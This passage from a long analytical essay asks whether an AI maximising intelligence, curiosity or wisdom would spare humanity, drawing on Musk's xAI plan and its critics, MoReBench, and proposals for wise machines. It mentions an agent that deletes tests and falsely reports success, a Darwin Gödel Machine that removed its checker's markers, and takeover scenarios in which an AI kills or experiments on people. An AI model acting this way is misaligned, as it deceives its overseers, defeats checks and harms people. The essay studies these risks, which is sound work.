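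*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* welcomes Sutton's wish to steer towards good futures, but rejects his assumption that humans will never manage to coordinate. The objection is strong because if people could agree to delay or prevent an AI takeover, it wouldn't be inevitable, and they would have to decide whether they wanted it.

Daniel Faggella interviews AI researchers about what should come after humanity. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton, he asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". He means a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing powers that nobody has yet imagined. Unlike de Garis, he allows that a successor could be brilliant without being worthy.

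### A world with nobody in it

Bostrom described such a successor in his book *Superintelligence*. He imagines what he calls "A Disneyland with no children", a society with technology far beyond ours and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious or has welfare that matters.

Slate Star Codex Abridged explains how competition could produce a world like this. Love, family, art and hobbies don't make anyone maximally productive, so minds that gave them up might outcompete those that didn't. Bostrom worries that consciousness may not be maximally productive either.

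An intelligence maximiser could favour agents without feelings even if it faced no competition. Two agents that always act alike get the same Legg-Hutter score, even if only one of them feels things. If the one with feelings used slightly more energy, the AI would choose the other and use the saved energy for more computing.

Some philosophers think that any system that processes information in the right way is conscious. If so, Bostrom's world might be impossible, because so much intelligence would always bring experience with it. His example still helps show what someone values. If someone says that a world with all that intelligence but no consciousness would be worthless, they value consciousness and have been treating intelligence as a sign of it. Faggella is in this position, and so is Elon Musk when he talks of expanding consciousness. Ross also thought that a universe without minds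 would contain nothing good in itself, and he counted knowledge as a state of mind, so a library that nobody ever read would have no value for him.

A committed intelligence maximiser has to say that the empty world is better than ours, since it contains more intelligence. Land's supporters try to soften this by saying that a universe full of paperclips would be dead, while one organised around growing intelligence could keep creating new kinds of value. But that makes intelligence a means again, valued for what it creates. They also can't promise that people would recognise the new values. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which defends Land, accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality.

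### Could physics supply a better goal?

Intelligence is attractive as a goal partly because it seems possible to define without referring to human tastes. According to Tegmark, this matters because words such as "delicious", "meaningful" and "good" trace back to human evolution, so a superintelligent AI might find that they have no precise meaning. Like Taylor's AI that wanted to please the gods, an AI built to get as many souls into heaven as possible would lose its goal if it discovered that there are no souls.

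A goal in terms of physical quantities wouldn't dissolve like this. Tegmark lists several that an AI could probably define exactly:

- the share of the universe's matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or the bacterium *E. coli*
- "causal entropy", a measure of how many future possibilities remain open
- the AI's ability to predict the future
- the computing capacity of the universe
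- the amount of consciousness, if a theory that equates it with a certain kind of integrated information is right.

Prediction and computing capacity are two versions of the goal that Özkural rejected, and Tegmark doesn't recommend either. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. Even consciousness, which he considers the most promising source of meaning, would be undesirable to maximise, because ten billion people in unbearable pain might have more of it in total than nine billion happy ones.

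Leike and Hutter's results suggest that prediction is less well defined than Tegmark's list implies, at least for an AI that acts. Computing capacity is easier to define, but pointless calculations count toward it as much as useful ones. Making these goals precise leaves out whatever made intelligence seem valuable, such as what someone understands or does with it.

Tegmark's standard, that a goal be defined in terms of arrangements of particles, is very high. Doctors mostly pursue health well without such a definition. They treat one patient at a time, and patients can tell them when something is wrong. Tegmark needs the higher standard because he is thinking of an AI that controls the entire future, with no one around to notice when a rough definition has stopped working.

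He also argues that a precise goal would probably be fatal to humans, because we are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. Whatever quantity an AI maximises, some other arrangement of the atoms in a human body will almost certainly contain more of it. Even the first item on his list, with humans as the organism, would lead an AI only to make as much human tissue as possible, and would give it no reason to keep anyone conscious.

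## Would a curious AI keep humans because they are interesting?

Elon Musk thinks at least one goal of this kind would lead an AI to keep people. In July 2023, soon after founding the AI company xAI, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander quotes the proposal at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

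Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI that had learned what is good might flip and do the opposite, which is called the Waluigi effect after Luigi's opposite in the Super Mario games. Alexander replies that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and it refused to praise Hitler even when he tried to lead it into doing so. His other reply doesn't depend on that result, which came from one chatbot in 2023. He argues that a curious AI could flip too, and might then sterilise the Earth because it preferred moon dust to cities.

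### From understanding the universe to keeping people

Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that the future will be very good to the degree that Grok, the company's AI model, sticks to that mission. His argument runs roughly as follows:

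1. An AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious, and it has to exist.
2. Understanding takes intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness. The AI will therefore want more intelligence, of more kinds, that lasts longer.
3. A curious AI will want to know where humanity is going, so it will want humanity to continue and expand.
4. Getting rid of people would gain the AI very little, perhaps a few more robots or solar cells, and it would lose the information associated with humanity.

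The first two steps are instrumental convergence again, with survival and intelligence as means to knowledge. They don't give the AI a reason to keep people. Musk expects human intelligence to fall below 1% of all intelligence, and doesn't think people could stay in control of vastly more intelligent AIs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, notes that the mission could mean either that humans come to understand the universe or that some mind does. Only the first meaning requires humans. Musk sounded closer to that meaning in 2024, when he said that "we" can better understand reality by expanding consciousness, according to Fortune. In the 2026 version, an AI could understand the universe alone, so the case for keeping people depends on the last two steps.

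Musk repeated the argument in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and settle other planets. His reason, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), was that a society on many planets offers more to study than a dead universe. He also told Isaacson that a superintelligent AI might not care to rule people, much as people don't interfere with chimpanzees in a forest. These ideas are consistent only if the AI is interested enough in people to protect them but not enough to interfere with them.

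The same month, Musk spoke to staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had just bought. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) recounts a report in *The Information* that he told them AI will inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX's AI division has to build it before other companies do. Landymore objects that if nobody can control it, it doesn't matter who builds it first. But the curiosity plan suggests an answer, because a company might be able to choose an AI's values even if it can't control the AI later. It would then matter even more whether curiosity is the right value to choose.

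### An easy way to answer the question

Mowshowitz notes that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer for it to arrange is "nowhere". Alexander similarly suggests that an AI that wants to know where every atom in the solar system is might destroy the solar system, because it could then be certain that it knew everything about what was left.

Whether this would tempt an AI depends on whether its goal is to have as few open questions as possible or to learn as much as possible. Suppose that humanity could develop in eight equally likely ways. An AI with the first goal could settle the question today by killing everyone. An AI with the second goal would learn nothing by doing that, because it already knows what the result would be, whereas watching which way humanity develops would give it 3 bits of information. The knowledge-seeking agents described earlier have the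 second goal, so they would rather watch. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" fits both goals.

### More interesting than what?

Musk compared humans with rocks. Patel accepted that humans are more interesting, but asked whether they are more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI needs variety as well as quantity, and that a tiny increase in the number of identical robots would be worth less than seeing how humanity might evolve.

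His reply is stronger than it may look. An AI might use all the sunlight that misses the Earth to repeat one experiment, such as tossing a coin of unknown bias. Each further bit of information about the bias takes more tosses than the last, so adding the Earth's tiny share of the light would teach the AI less than a billionth of a bit. Almost any new fact about people would be worth more. A curious AI therefore has a reason to leave the Earth alone, whereas an intelligence maximiser has no reason to give up even a tiny gain from using it.

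However, Mowshowitz asks why an AI that finds identical robots dull wouldn't make them different from one another. Patel suggested a million varieties. Alexander wonders whether intelligent lizard-people might be more interesting than humans, especially after the AI has studied humans for a thousand years. To survive, people have to be more informative than the AI's best alternative use of the Earth. This gets harder over time, since a more capable AI can think of better uses for a planet.

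Mowshowitz also objects that Musk changes the goal partway through, from understanding the universe to observing interesting things. These aims are different, because someone can watch a fascinating thing for years without understanding it, or completely understand something dull.

### Is a living society the cheapest source?

An AI that was more curious about people than about anything else might still not need them alive. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. If detailed simulations took too many resources, it could use crude ones, like the residents in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. He predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

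A rough calculation supports him on the energy required. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use about 160 gigawatts, roughly a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if simulating a brain took as much power as the brain itself, an AI could simulate all of humanity with that much power and use the rest of the sunlight for something else. Almost all the sunlight that a living planet absorbs goes to things other than human thought.

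But a simulation can show only what follows from the scans and from the AI's theory of how people work. If either is slightly wrong, the simulated society will drift away from the real one, as a weather forecast does from the weather. Musk says of engineering that "Reality is the best verifier," and similarly, the AI could find the error only by comparing the simulation with real people.

How much this protects people depends on what the AI wants to know. If it wants to know what humanity will actually do next century, it needs real people. But a simulated society that diverges from the real one is still a useful example for an AI looking for general laws about how societies rise and fall. The AI might keep some real people to check its theory against, but it wouldn't need all eight billion.

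### Would people stay interesting?

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". He also mentions researchers who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Musk's theory about the universe has the same weakness. He told Patel and Collison that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will keep it running only as long as it stays interesting, because "We terminate the boring simulation." If he is right about how curious beings treat boring worlds, a curious AI would get rid of humanity once it found us boring.

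One could reply that human societies keep changing, whereas happy rat colonies are all much alike. People invent religions, currencies and musical instruments, and each invention changes how they live. An AI that had learned everything about medieval Europe would still have had a lot to learn from the Industrial Revolution.

Still, a society can be unpredictable without being informative, like a coin that the AI already knows to be fair. An AI that understood politics thoroughly might learn little from a close election, even though it couldn't predict the winner, because either result would fit its theory of politics. How much it learned would depend on how often people did something the theory hadn't allowed for, and for a very capable AI that might become rare.

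Rewarding the AI for watching anything it can't predict would keep people from becoming dull, but it would also make noise more interesting than people, as it was for the simulated agents that stayed beside a noisy tile. English text carries roughly 1 bit of information per letter, while random letters carry about 4.7, so by this measure a page of random letters is almost five times as interesting as a page of English. Alexander worries that an AI might replace people with random noise for this reason.

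If designers measure interest by counting all unpredictability, static will score higher than people. They could instead count only what the AI learns, but people would eventually score low if the AI ran out of things to learn from them. Neither measure matches what people mean by "interesting". Most people would rather hear about a neighbour's divorce than the exact position of a pebble, even if the pebble's position contains more bits of information.

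An AI could also find the wrong things about people interesting. In one of Alexander's examples, the most complex and unpredictable thing about us is how our fingerprints form, so the AI grows a trillion fingers in vats. It feeds everyone nutrient sludge, because our food culture follows from a few taste receptors and so doesn't interest it.

### Could anyone train an AI to be curious in the right way?

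Alexander doubts that xAI could build a maximally curious AI. Suppose trainers reward an AI whenever it seems curious and punish it whenever it doesn't, and it goes on to discover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. A curious AI would do these things, but so might an AI that wants to be certain about every atom, or one that is curious only about things that already exist. The last of these might ban people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated and it wouldn't be curious about them.

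These AIs would pass the same tests until they became powerful enough to act differently. Alexander says the problem is no worse for xAI than for any other AI company, but he thinks parts of Musk's plan would make it harder to solve. Companies can test whether an AI follows orders while it does ordinary office work, but curiosity isn't much use in that work. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it started cutting people up, but an AI that was only curious would have no reason to stop.

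When Musk describes Grok's values on Cheeky Pint, he talks mostly about truth. He wants Grok to say what is correct instead of what is "politically correct", and to reason from premises that are true and consistent. He fears that forcing an AI to lie or to hold incompatible beliefs could make it go insane. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, so it decides to kill them and deliver their bodies.

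Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists also discovered new physics. They had to be honest about nature, but that was no reason to give them more power. Musk answered that a scientist stuck in a bad system doesn't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it doesn't show that seeking the truth makes anyone care about other people.

Patel then asked how xAI would stop a model from cheating on the tests it learns from. Musk said nobody can fool physics, since a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk agreed that tools for tracing an AI's mistakes and attempts at deception are very important, and said xAI was developing them. xAI might use such tools to discover that Grok had the wrong kind of curiosity, but it would need some other way to work out which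 kind is right.

When Patel asked whether a chimpanzee reserve was the best that people could hope for, Musk said he would tell Grok, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." Mowshowitz calls this profoundly unserious. Whether or not Musk was joking, his answer adds a second value, loyalty, to curiosity. If curiosity were enough to make an AI help humanity expand, Musk wouldn't need to remind it. If it does need reminding, then loyalty rather than curiosity is protecting people. Musk presents this as a matter of probabilities and says that trying is better than not trying.

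### Why a patient AI might wait

The best defence of Musk's idea is that an AI that spares people can change its mind later, whereas killing them is irreversible. As long as the AI might be wrong about how much people could still teach it, it has a reason to wait, which economists call *option value*. This argument doesn't require people to be the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the Earth.

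For example, suppose that an AI could learn 200 bits by turning the Earth into instruments. It also thinks there is a 1% chance that, within a year, people will reveal 10,000 bits that it hasn't thought to look for. On average, that is only 100 bits, so if the AI had to choose once and for all, it would take the instruments. But it can wait a year and then decide. If it values information 10% less for each year of delay, waiting is worth

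$$0.9 \times (0.01 \times 10{,}000 + 0.99 \times 200) \approx 268 \text{ bits}$$

which is more than 200, so it waits. It would keep waiting from year to year until the chance of such a discovery fell below about 0.23%. A more patient AI, which valued information only 1% less for each year of delay, would wait until the chance fell below about 0.02%.

Musk comes close to this argument when he says that an AI that eliminated humanity would no longer see how humanity might evolve. The argument works best if the AI is patient, knows that it doesn't yet understand people and has plenty of other matter to use in the meantime. An AI that could use the rest of the solar system would lose little by leaving the Earth for last.

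Waiting makes less sense if a rival might take the Earth first, or if the AI can keep a copy. If it had scans of everyone and enough stored DNA to start again, killing people would no longer seem irreversible. A careful AI might doubt that its records were complete and keep people alive, but that doubt would be their only protection, and each improvement in scanning would reduce it.

### What being interesting would protect

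An AI could keep the option open without keeping everyone. A few thousand people might be enough to preserve the species, and an AI that wanted variety would choose them for their differences. The last speakers of a rare language would be safer than the residents of a large suburb, because most of those residents would closely resemble people elsewhere.

Curiosity wouldn't give the AI a reason to make people happy, either. Alexander points out that it might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and poke at them. Özkural also thought that a knowledge-seeking AI might experiment on people. Many of the most interesting periods in history were terrible to live through, and Mowshowitz asks whether anyone would enjoy a world that an AI had made as interesting to itself as possible.

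Musk is right that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. But people have also cleared chimpanzees' forests and used chimpanzees in medical experiments, often out of curiosity. Many who campaigned against the experiments did so because they cared about the animals, which is a different motive from curiosity.

Curiosity might protect one kind of freedom. An AI that wanted to see how people develop on their own would have a reason not to cage or command them, since that would change what it was trying to observe. For the same reason, it would not stop their epidemics or famines.

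## Would wisdom restrain it?

Özkural called the goal of the curious AI on his list "maximize wisdom". He described a machine that spends its life in contemplation and whose only aim is to understand. It would build particle accelerators out of black holes and try to create pocket universes. He thought it might also torture people to measure how much pain they can stand, because the goal of extracting information is "rather ruthless".

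Wisdom in this sense is just truthful information, and Özkural thought that even an AI whose only goal was to predict well would need it. An intelligence maximiser would therefore gather it too, but this wisdom would restrain the AI no more than a larger memory would.

Özkural also feared that the AI could become an "infovore" that devours whole star systems, digitising them and storing them in its archive. He thought this depended on exactly how the goal was defined. A complete record of the Earth would need at least one bit for each atom, so if ordinary matter stores about one bit per atom, the record would fill at least another Earth. An AI that counted only what was in its archive would therefore have to use up one planet to store another, while an AI that also counted whatever it could look up could leave the planet in place and treat it as its own record.

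### Knowing a lot and judging well

Aristotle had separate words for two things that English calls wisdom. *Sophia* is knowledge of the deepest truths. *Phronesis*, or practical wisdom, is good judgement about how to live and act. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he mentions the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras, who were said to know remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for themselves.

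Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at reaching whatever goal a person has. He admired cleverness in someone with good aims and called it villainy in someone with bad ones. He thought nobody could be practically wise without a good character, because character makes people aim at the right things. By his standard, an intelligence maximiser could become the cleverest thing in the universe without being practically wise.

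The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell made a related complaint about science in *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984). He argued that universities are wrong to pursue knowledge first and leave its uses for later, because what people do, rather than what they know, solves problems such as war and poverty. He wanted researchers to start from these problems, propose and criticise possible actions, and seek knowledge as part of that work. He defined wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others, where "realise" means both to notice and to make happen.

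Maxwell also wanted scientists to keep their aims open to criticism, because aims, like theories, can be mistaken. The AI that maximises truthful information would revise its theories but never its aim.

### Would a cleverer AI learn what is worth wanting?

Özkural was more hopeful about intelligence in general. He wrote that more intelligence helps agents understand the world, including ethics, and form better goals. He pointed out that industrial robots have killed people in accidents, and that a more intelligent robot might react in time to save someone. But the robot must already aim to save people, and intelligence only makes it better at doing so.

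Özkural's optimism is hard to reconcile with his own list, where AIs torture, steal and wage war even though they are far more capable than any human. The two are consistent only if an AI can learn about ethics without changing its goal. He seems to accept this when he says that intelligent action requires intelligent goals, which designers can program.

Some *moral realists*, who believe that there are facts about what is good whatever anyone thinks, expect more from intelligence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

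1. It is a fact that some things are worth pursuing and others are not.
2. A superintelligent AI would be good at discovering facts of every kind, including those it can't observe, such as the facts of mathematics.
3. It would therefore discover that filling the universe with paperclips isn't worth doing.
4. A fully rational agent does what it has most reason to do, so it would stop.

Realists often use an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he knows that agony hurts just as much on a Tuesday and that "Tuesday" is only a label. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, and realists expect a superintelligent AI to see that its own silly goal is irrational too.

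But the man in the example isn't missing any facts, and he plans consistently. If intelligence were enough to correct him, he would already have corrected himself. Parfit was arguing about what it is rational to want, not predicting what a clever mind will want.

The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks. Believing that 7 is an even number soon leads to a contradiction, but caring only about making good predictions may never lead to one, so an AI could examine such a goal indefinitely without finding an error.

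Even if the AI discovered the moral facts, it might not care about them, because an agent can know a rule without wanting to follow it. A knowledge-seeking agent that learned that torture is wrong would value this fact only for the amount of information it contained, and would continue its experiments even if they involved torture.

Realists can reply that anyone who really understands why torture is wrong feels some reluctance to do it, so an AI that felt none wouldn't have understood. That may be true, but the AI could design computers or take Mercury apart without the understanding that would have stopped it, so it could still be extremely dangerous.

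Another advantage an intelligence maximiser has over a paperclip maker is that its goal isn't obviously silly. Aristotle and Ross both thought that knowledge is good in itself. If they were right, an AI that sought knowledge and consulted the moral facts would find that its goal was worthwhile. It would restrain itself only if it also discovered that other things are worthwhile and that it should sometimes give up knowledge for them.

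### What tests of language models have found

If intelligence brings moral insight, more capable models should reason better about ethics. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests this with 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, an AI research agent must decide whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 to 3. A language model checked other models' reasoning against the criteria. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did.

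Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test made models look worse than they are. They found that 44% of the criteria for the 500 public dilemmas broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. They had one language model rewrite these criteria and another review the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100. The table shows five of these models.

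| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

The rise isn't very impressive in itself, because broader criteria are easier to meet. More strikingly, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did about as well as GPT-5.4.

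Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89.0% of the experts' points, and those of LLaMA 3.2 3B, an even smaller model than Gemma, covered 81.2%. Knowing what people consider morally relevant therefore seems to take little intelligence. Using that knowledge unprompted is harder. When the two models simply discussed the dilemmas, LLaMA scored 54.4 and Claude 70.9. Gemma is also small but scored nearly as well as Claude on the full set, so how developers train a model may matter more than its size.

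These results give little support to the idea that moral insight grows with intelligence, but they don't refute it. Almost every model scores about 90, so the test can't show whether a much more intelligent model would have more insight. The criteria may also reward thoroughness more than judgement. Chiu and colleagues had experts write 500-word analyses of 30 dilemmas, and on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, even the high-quality ones averaged only 0.53 and 0.55.

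Models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

But a model gives up nothing by writing a wise answer. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a research review, describes practical wisdom as noticing what matters ethically, thinking of several possible responses, and carrying out the best one. The dilemmas test the first two abilities but not the third. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on them and still fail in messier situations. They cite a finding by Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

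Psychologists haven't settled how to measure wisdom in people either. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* uses Justin Brienza and colleagues' 21-item questionnaire about habits such as imagining the other person's position and looking for a compromise. The questionnaire's scores correlate with other measures of wisdom at only 0.19 to 0.39, so they share only 4% to 15% of their variation with them. A machine that scored well on one measure might do badly on another.

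### A layer that questions the goal

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, thinks designers will have to build wisdom into a system, because making it more intelligent won't make it wise. He imagines a coding agent told to clean up a repository, a project's collection of files. It deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The agent is intelligent enough to follow the instruction but lacks the wisdom to see what it shouldn't destroy.

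His remedy is a separate layer above the part of the AI that plans. Before the AI acts, the layer has to settle how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo. It has four components:

- One rewrites the AI's objective to take account of these three things.
- Another checks whether the proposed action is acceptable "under legitimate governance". A surgeon's cut can pass this check, although it does harm.
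- A controller deals with conflicts. It can choose the revised objective, take a temporary step that it can reverse, refer the matter to people, or refuse.
- A revision channel lets people change the rules. Some rules are meant to resist change, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change his mind.

Chang doesn't want the layer to combine its ratings into a single score, because a high rating in one respect could then make up for a disastrous one in another. Suppose it rates a plan to dismantle the Earth in six respects, giving it 0 for avoiding irreversible loss and 0.95 in the other five. The average is a respectable 0.79, but the plan fails if each rating has its own minimum.

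Looking further ahead wouldn't restrain an intelligence maximiser, since a patient AI has more reason to build a Dyson swarm than an impatient one. The other two requirements would restrain it, because the people who live on the Earth have an interest in keeping it and nobody could rebuild it once it was dismantled.

The layer would judge by rules that people set and revise through legitimate institutions, and Chang doesn't claim that it would know the moral truth. He counts an institution as legitimate if it follows proper procedures, is genuinely accountable and hasn't been captured by wrongdoers. He admits that this can be hard to establish. For example, an employee who discovers that their company is defrauding the public can't settle the matter by asking the company for permission to report it.

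No experimental evidence yet shows that the layer would work. Chang supports the design with eight cases, including social media, the surgeon and Odysseus, and leaves the formulas and tests to later work. He also points out that models still flatter users and invent facts although they have become far more capable, but this doesn't show that greater capability will never remove these faults. His other main argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, which the moral realists dispute.

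A self-improving AI might not keep the layer. If intelligence is still the planning part's only goal, the layer is an obstacle, and each improvement makes the AI better at getting around it. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine learned to remove the markers that its checking program relied on. But if the layer rewrites the objective before the AI adopts it, the AI never becomes an intelligence maximiser and is restrained by having a different goal.

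### Knowing its own limits

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, start from human psychology and describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that nobody can solve by calculation, because values conflict or the future is too uncertain. Many of these strategies are rules of thumb that often contradict each other, such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". A wise person can tell which one fits the situation.

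This takes *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a world-class cardiologist realises she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. They think AI is weakest at this kind of thinking, since language models often make up an answer when the right response is "I don't know".

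They suggest several ways to build it in. An AI could stop whenever its confidence fell below a set level, then reconsider or ask for an outside check. A separate program could audit its reasoning. Developers could first train a model to recognise when humility is needed and then train it to act humbly. They could also reward the model only when both its answer and its strategy were right, because a model can reach a good answer for bad reasons.

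The article is an opinion piece and reports no new experiments. As evidence that wisdom makes agents safer, Johnson and colleagues cite research in which people with wise metacognition cared more about the common good. But most people care about others to some extent before they learn to reason wisely. An AI that started without that concern might learn the same habits of thought and still not care about others.

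Humility could even make things worse in an intelligence maximiser. The cardiologist wants her patient to recover, so she asks for help when she reaches the limit of her knowledge. An intelligence maximiser's goal is to overcome such limits, so on reaching one it might build another computer.

Doubt about its goal would restrain it much more. Suppose an AI wants to do whatever is truly worthwhile. The AI is almost certain that this means increasing intelligence, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it means preserving human life. It rates each from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). Using the sunlight that falls on the Earth would raise intelligence by less than a billionth and reduce human life to 0. The expected loss is a millionth, over 1,000 times the expected gain, so the AI would leave the Earth alone.

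The same reasoning would also protect anything with a one-in-a-million chance of being what matters, including the craters on Mercury, so the AI would need to judge which doubts to take seriously. It would also have to want to do what is worthwhile, which an intelligence maximiser doesn't.

Johnson and colleagues hope to give AIs the right strategies instead of choosing values for them, because people disagree about values and fixing today's could hinder moral progress. For example, an AI might lean towards doing nothing if an action would cause harm according to any one of several human norms. But someone has to choose those norms. An AI that balances different viewpoints also needs to know whose to include, because it could follow that strategy by carefully weighing the opinions of a billion copies of itself.

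They also leave open how closely a machine's wisdom would resemble ours. People rely on rules of thumb partly because thinking is tiring and slow, whereas an AI with plenty of computing power might sensibly think for much longer. They ask how humans would recognise an AI wiser than themselves. If it recommended something that seemed terrible, we might be unable to tell whether it understood something we didn't or had gone wrong.

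### By what standard?

People can question one goal because they have others. A miser may notice that his children no longer visit and wonder whether the money was worth it. Chang uses the story of Gilgamesh, who fails to find immortality and returns to the walls of his city, Uruk. Gilgamesh can settle for the city because he cares about something besides living forever.

An AI with a single goal has no other value to weigh it against. If it asked whether intelligence was worth maximising, it could only check whether doing so led to more intelligence, and the answer would be yes. Johnson and colleagues want people and AIs to keep adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, but an AI with only one goal would have no conflicts to resolve this way.

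Designers could give the AI another standard, such as moral truth, human norms or Maxwell's "what is of value in life". But if that standard can overrule the goal of intelligence, it is the AI's final goal, and intelligence becomes a means again. The designers then have to specify the standard correctly, which was the problem they hoped wisdom would solve.

One advantage of Chang's proposal is that people make the final decision. The AI would only need to reliably ask them and accept their answer, so it wouldn't need a complete account of what is good. For this to work, it must not manipulate the people it asks, and they must be able to understand what they are approving. It also matters who they are, since some people, such as Hugo de Garis, might tell the AI to continue.

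## Would a richer goal, a fixed budget or no goal at all be safer?

Özkural thought that maximising intelligence was useful "only in tandem with other goals". The goal he favoured, preserving life and culture, combines two. An AI with this goal would seed barren planets, keep inhabited ones habitable for longer and help their societies develop technology. It would also value variety, because diverse populations adapt better.

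Özkural suggests counting the interesting information that a society produces. How much of human culture the AI would preserve depends on what counts as interesting. If any new information counts, the AI would keep songs and recipes. If only technology and science that improves predictions count, half of the mixed goal comes very close to the goal of predicting well, which he had rejected.

### Dividing one unit of resources

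Adding a second goal may change nothing. Suppose that an AI has one unit of resources. It puts *x* into intelligence and the rest into life, and it gives intelligence nine times as much weight:

$$9x + (1 - x) = 1 + 8x$$

The score rises whenever the AI moves resources from life to intelligence, so life gets nothing even though the AI values it. Weights of 51 and 49 would lead to the same result, because intelligence would still be a slightly better use of the resources.

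The result is different if the AI adds up logarithms:

$$9 \ln x + \ln(1 - x)$$

A logarithm grows ever more slowly as a quantity increases and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so the AI never gives up all of either good. The gain from a little more intelligence, 9/*x*, equals the loss from a little less life, 1/(1 − *x*), when *x* is 0.9, which leaves a tenth for life.

Life would still keep a tenth if the AI invented a computer twice as good, because that would add the same amount to the score however the AI divided its resources. If the score used square roots instead, with the same weights, life would keep about 1.2%, and the better computer would cut that to 0.6%. So designers have to choose how the goals combine as well as what they are. They also have to define what counts as life, or the AI might fill its quota with bacteria on Mars and use the Earth for computers.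 Keeping a tenth for life also means giving up a tenth of the intelligence they could have had.

Rewarding intelligence for its own sake can also keep an AI from pursuing its other goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 points a step. If the designers also give 5 points for every step in the intermediate state, the agent does best by staying there forever. In the same way, an AI that was supposed to become intelligent and then protect life might never start protecting life. If intelligence is useful for protecting life, the AI already has a reason to seek it without an extra reward.

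### For everyone's benefit

Özkural also thought a goal is almost always better if the AI pursues it for everyone. His survival-seeking AI would then try to keep everyone alive and bring peace to the galaxies. His capitalist AI would make everyone richer, or give everyone a fair share.

Those two versions of the capitalist's goal would distribute wealth very differently. If the AI maximises total wealth, and one investor earns slightly higher returns than anyone else, it gives that investor everything. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms of each person's wealth, it divides a fixed amount equally. But someone still has to decide who counts as a person. If copies of the AI counted, eight billion people sharing equally with 792 billion copies would get 1% between them.

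A company that built a selfless AI would give up any special treatment for itself, which might make it hard to persuade investors to fund such an AI.

### What the goal leaves out

Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) argues that no simple goal is good enough. He thinks people who propose one don't notice how complicated their idea of a good outcome is, because they never think of the terrible plans that would also satisfy the simple goal. He concludes that an AI without human values would create a future worthless from a human point of view. Özkural replies that human values contradict each other and that most people aren't good at ethics, so an AI that learned from everyone would learn many harmful ideas.

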